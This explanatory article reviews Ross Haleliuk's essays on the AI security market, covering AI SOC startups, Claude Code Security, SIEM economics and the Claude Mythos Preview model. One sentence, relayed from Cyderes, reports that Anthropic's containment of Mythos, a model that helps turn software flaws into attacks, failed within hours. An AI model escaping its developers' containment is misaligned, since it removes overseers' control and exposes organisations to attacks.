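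Most of the companies on the map were founded before the excitement about ChatGPT. Some startups in this market had changed direction in response to it. Lakera's chief executive told Axios' *Inside the startup market trying to capitalize on AI security* (2023) that the company began in 2021 by securing algorithms for biometrics and medical imaging, and switched to AI models at the end of 2022 because customers asked for it. It was still unclear how investors would get their money back. Some of the startups might sell their products to a large vendor such as CrowdStrike, while others hoped AI security would become its own market.

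### The cloud as a guide to AI

Around January 2024, Haleliuk distinguished security for AI from AI for security in *It's complicated*, a long Venture in Security essay. Security for AI means protecting AI systems, their data and their permissions from attack or misuse. AI for security means using AI for defensive work, such as investigating alerts or fixing flawed code.

On the first subject, he used the cloud as a guide. He wrote that security products had usually followed companies' adoption of a new technology by three to five years. Companies experiment with the technology, discover its risks and buy a separate tool for each one. Eventually they tire of managing so many tools, and one vendor combines them in a platform. This took a long time with the cloud. Amazon launched its first public cloud service in 2004, but Orca and Wiz, his examples of large cloud security platforms, were founded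 in 2019 and 2020.

If AI followed the same path, the first companies to secure it would be too early. But he thought AI already differed in one respect, because employees were using ChatGPT without waiting for permission, while a developer could not move a company to the cloud alone. Governments were also discussing rules for AI much sooner. He quoted Guru Chahal and Nnamdi Iregbulem of the venture firm Lightspeed, who expected a new category of platforms to secure AI.

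Haleliuk doubted that anyone could design such a platform before AI infrastructure settled. Nobody knew which models companies would use, or how much security the model developers would build in. He imagined a founder in 2005 deciding whether to protect customers of Amazon's cloud or those of SoftLayer, which later became IBM Cloud. If the founder had picked SoftLayer, the company would have failed.

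Investors were nevertheless giving $50 million to $100 million to AI security startups that did not yet have meaningful revenue. This made the money axis on his map an even weaker guide to success.

He was more excited about AI for security, particularly for problems that involve both speed and scale. Phishing involves both, because a large company receives far too many emails for people to check each one before an employee opens it. Responding to a serious attack is urgent but rare, so automating it saves less work. By his reasoning, AI was well suited to sorting alerts and reviewing millions of lines of code.

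Haleliuk was right about code, as two years later the AI company Anthropic was offering a product that did what he had described. His remarks on the limits of AI models apply only to those of early 2024, which he called expensive, slow and prone to faulty reasoning. He also pointed out that a search in Splunk, a widely used SIEM, fails unless the query is exact. In April 2026 he wrote that AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, were good enough to find and query a company's data wherever it was stored.

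The three-to-five-year lag is harder to check because he did not define adoption. Vendors, at least, did not wait to focus on AI. In Fortune (2025), Chahal described the Cyber 60, a list of security startups, as "wall-to-wall focused on AI". Lightspeed, which invests in such companies, creates the list with the magazine. The list shows what startups were selling but doesn't measure how much customers had bought.

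No vendor has clearly won the market for securing AI, which supports Haleliuk's caution about platforms. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu maintain a catalogue of 239 products for defending AI systems. Zeltser found that established vendors had quickly extended their products to AI versions of things they already protected, while startups and established vendors were still competing to protect newer kinds of AI asset. Axios' *CrowdStrike's CTO is leaving to launch an AI-cyber fund* (2026) reported in August that Elia Zaitsev was starting a venture firm, Cognition, to find a category-defining security platform early. Cognition was seeking $170 million for a bet much like the one Lightspeed had described more than two years earlier.

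### What AI changed for startups

By 2025 dozens of startups were selling AI for security operations centres (SOCs). In *Today's AI-powered SOC companies are tomorrow's security service providers* (March 2025), Haleliuk divided them by who would operate the software. Some sold it for customers' own analysts to use, while others used it themselves to provide managed detection and response (MDR).

He predicted that both groups would become service providers, because most companies cannot staff a SOC and automating junior analysts' work does not give them the senior people they lack. He also doubted that efficiency alone would win the market. He guessed that two providers, Expel and Arctic Wolf, already closed 90–95% of alerts automatically, yet all venture-funded MDR companies together probably held less than 10% of the market. Smaller companies tend to buy security from the firm that already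 runs their computers, because they know and trust it.

So far the two groups have not clearly merged. Software Analyst's *AI SOC Technoscope Series* (2026) describes buyers choosing where an AI SOC should fit among their existing security systems. It advises them to ask what the product can safely do without approval and what their own organisation must supply. A customer would ask these questions if it expected to stay involved in running the product, though smaller companies may be buying differently.

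That October, Haleliuk argued in *AI doesn't make it much easier to build security startups* that AI would help customers a great deal but founders less. He thought customers would benefit because well over 90% of a security team's work is routine, such as collecting evidence for auditors. AI also lets founders build a prototype quickly, but a prospect may like the prototype without agreeing to pay for it.

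He gave an example of a feature that used to take nine months to build and now takes six. If selling it still takes a year, the time from concept to first paying customer falls from 21 months to 18. Development takes a third less time, but the whole process takes only about 14% less. Buyers worried about AI-generated code may also spend longer evaluating it, which could use up the time saved. He thought startups would still need experienced engineers for similar reasons, and called AI an "amplifier" of ability that could not make up for a lack of it.

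In November he applied this to investment. *Most cyber companies simply can't scale as fast* cites the venture firm Bessemer's finding that leading software companies used to need about seven years to reach $100 million in annual recurring revenue. The fastest AI startups were doing it in about a year and a half. Zscaler, one of the great successes in security, took ten years to reach that mark.

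Haleliuk argued that security companies grow only as fast as they earn trust. He compared a security startup on track for $1.7 million in annual revenue after 18 months of selling with a financial technology startup that had reached $5 million in ten months. He thought an investor free to choose any industry would probably prefer the second, so he expected many generalist venture firms to leave security to specialist investors.

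PitchBook (2025) has since reported that security startups using AI attracted larger deals and bigger increases in valuation than other security startups, so AI may help a security startup raise money even if it does little to shorten the sale. A 2026 opinion piece in CyberScoop described larger funding rounds going to fewer companies. Neither source shows whether generalists are leaving, so his forecast is still open.

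Artemis Security may be an exception to his claim about growth. Haleliuk had allowed for exceptions and joked that someone would always find one. Artemis said its revenue had grown more than 100-fold in a year and that it had raised $70 million, according to *Artemis Security names Arun Singh Chief Growth Officer* (Salivio, 2026). Growth from $20,000 to $2 million would also be 100-fold, so the multiple means little without the starting revenue.

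### Claude Code Security and the fall in share prices

In early 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, which searches a company's code for flaws and suggests fixes for people to review. Shares in security companies fell, some by as much as 20%, and people on social media declared the industry dead. Haleliuk responded in Venture in Security in March with *Anthropic won't kill cyber, but it will kill some companies*.

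The product finds flaws in code, which he argued is important but makes up a small part of security. Companies also have to remove old accounts, correct mistakes in their cloud settings, notice intruders and restore systems after an attack. Even a perfect code scanner would do none of this, so he saw no threat to Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Zscaler or Okta.

He then argued that AI would increase demand for the rest. In his view, many companies have avoided breaches only because attackers lacked the time and skill to examine them closely. AI reduces the time and skill needed, so companies will have to fix weaknesses they could previously leave alone. They will also have more to protect, because AI makes software quicker to write, and each AI assistant needs an account and access to data. He compared this with the cloud, which led companies to build software faster and need new kinds of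 security products, although many people had expected it to solve security.

Static code scanning, which searches source code for flaws without running the program, was the exception. Usually a scanner produces a list of problems, and the security team has to persuade developers to fix them. If the AI that writes the code can also check and correct it, developers can accept the fix while they are still working. Haleliuk concluded that companies selling only a scanner would find it very hard to justify their product. He expected tools that help teams design secure products or monitor running software to do better. He named several startups of both kinds and called founders in the field his friends, but did not say whether he had invested in any of the startups.

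The first step convincingly describes Claude Code Security. But investors who sold CrowdStrike shares need not have believed that a code scanner could replace the company's products. They may have been worrying about what Anthropic would sell next. Haleliuk's answer depends on AI companies having a special advantage in code because they already generate it. Those companies might also find a way to sell products that investigate alerts or manage access, areas where he had himself said AI agents could do much of the work.

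His argument about demand also doesn't settle who will get the money, since companies could spend far more on security and still give a growing share of it to AI developers. The founders of Cognition were more optimistic about security vendors. They expected AI to give attackers new targets and a major new security company to emerge to defend them, though as venture investors they needed only one or two investments to succeed. Haleliuk has a similar interest in growth, since his startup works in AI and security.

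### Logs, budgets and AI agents

The next month, in *AI might be killing traditional SIEMs*, Haleliuk reconsidered data gravity, the pull of large data stores, which he had written about in 2023 and in his book. He wrote that the idea now made very little sense because AI agents can search data wherever it is.

This threatens SIEM vendors because they have usually charged by the amount of data customers send them. Suppose, using an invented figure, that 60% of a company's logs are routine network records that its analysts rarely read. If an agent can fetch them from Amazon or Google when they are needed to investigate an alert, the company can stop sending them to its SIEM, and its SIEM bill could fall by more than half.

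Haleliuk did not expect SIEMs to disappear within a year. Splunk was still the largest, and SIEM still dominated large companies' security budgets. He thought companies would keep several smaller stores of data, and that vendors would increasingly compete to be the place where staff investigate and resolve problems. He called this "workflow gravity". He also thought vendors that had already collected a lot of data would keep their advantage, because they could use it to train better models.

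But an agent that looks up records after an alert does only part of a SIEM's job. Something still has to search the incoming logs and raise the alert, and the records have to exist when the agent looks for them. So the argument is stronger against sending everything to one vendor than against SIEM as a whole. Haleliuk disclosed that he had invested in some companies in these markets and named only established ones. He also noted that the issue's sponsor, Tines, sold workflow automation.

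A week later he described two major changes in security, one in AI and the other in how companies buy security products. About ten years earlier, a vendor could win a sale by showing a CISO serious problems that the security team had missed. Haleliuk (2026) argued that by 2026 CISOs already knew about more problems than their teams could fix, and finance chiefs wanted to see a return on their spending.

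AI makes it easier for security vendors to show that their products save work. Buyers can count the hours a team no longer spends on access reviews, but they cannot tell which product will stop the next attack. Haleliuk advised founders to offer at least two of three benefits: better protection, less work and lower costs. A low price alone could put off security buyers, who tend to take it as a sign of poor quality.

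### Mythos and the old fundamentals

That spring the industry also worried about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws and help turn them into working attacks. On 12 May, Haleliuk argued that Mythos mostly made existing weaknesses easier to exploit. He expected more breaches, but thought the companies best prepared for AI attacks were those already prepared for ransomware. These companies knew which machines they owned, installed updates, limited employees' access and divided their networks so intruders could not move freely.

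He attributed over 90% of security incidents to a "lack of operational discipline", meaning a failure to do this routine work consistently, but he did not blame carelessness. For example, an employee who changes jobs within a company often keeps old permissions because nobody is sure what will stop working without them. Across thousands of employees and hundreds of applications, the leftover access becomes very hard to clear up.

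The phrase comes from Yaron Levi, the CISO of Dolby, and Haleliuk was surprised that it had not become a generally accepted term. To support his 90% figure, Haleliuk pointed to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, but he quoted no figure from it. Getting a percentage from Verizon's data would require deciding which breaches count. An attack through a flaw that the company could have fixed six months earlier clearly does. If an employee types a password into a convincing fake website, analysts may disagree about whether to blame the trick or the company's reliance on passwords. The 90% figure is therefore Haleliuk's judgement, not a finding of the report.

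Even an accurate figure would describe only past attacks. In March, Haleliuk had argued that attackers' limited time had protected many companies but would soon stop doing so. If he is right, the causes of past breaches may be a poor guide to future ones.

Cyderes, a security services company, was much more alarmed. Eleven days after its first analysis of the Mythos release, it argued that its readers' defences had new gaps, because Anthropic's containment of the model had failed within hours and other AI companies were hurrying to release similar ones. Cyderes benefits if customers are worried, but its point about timing is reasonable. The consultancy TrustedSec took a view closer to Haleliuk's. It rejected the idea that the average organisation's main problem was now AI attacks that exploit unknown flaws. It still considered Mythos a meaningful advance that would further shorten the time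 between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks.

In July 2026, two months after Haleliuk's post, Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its regular monthly release, more than three times the record of 206 set in June, according to SANS's *SEC536* (2026). Attackers were already using three of them, and the US cybersecurity agency set three-day deadlines for fixing two of those three. Haleliuk had praised companies whose engineers each week updated the outside code they relied on, but a team that installed Microsoft's fixes weekly could miss a three-day deadline. Installing updates was still the right defence, as he had said, but companies had to do it much faster.

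### AI safety

Haleliuk says very little about catastrophic risk or misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. He usually treats AI agents as accounts whose access a company must limit, and AI models as tools for attackers or defenders. In the April post on SIEM, he explicitly set aside artificial general intelligence and agents "taking over". The 2024 essay quotes Caleb Sima, who chaired an AI safety initiative at the Cloud Security Alliance, but the quote is about whether confidential data that employees enter into ChatGPT could leak to attackers.

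Haleliuk's *Sitemap* (2026) also lists a February post called *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common*. The title does not mention AI, and "safety" could just as easily mean preventing accidents in factories or aircraft as AI safety.
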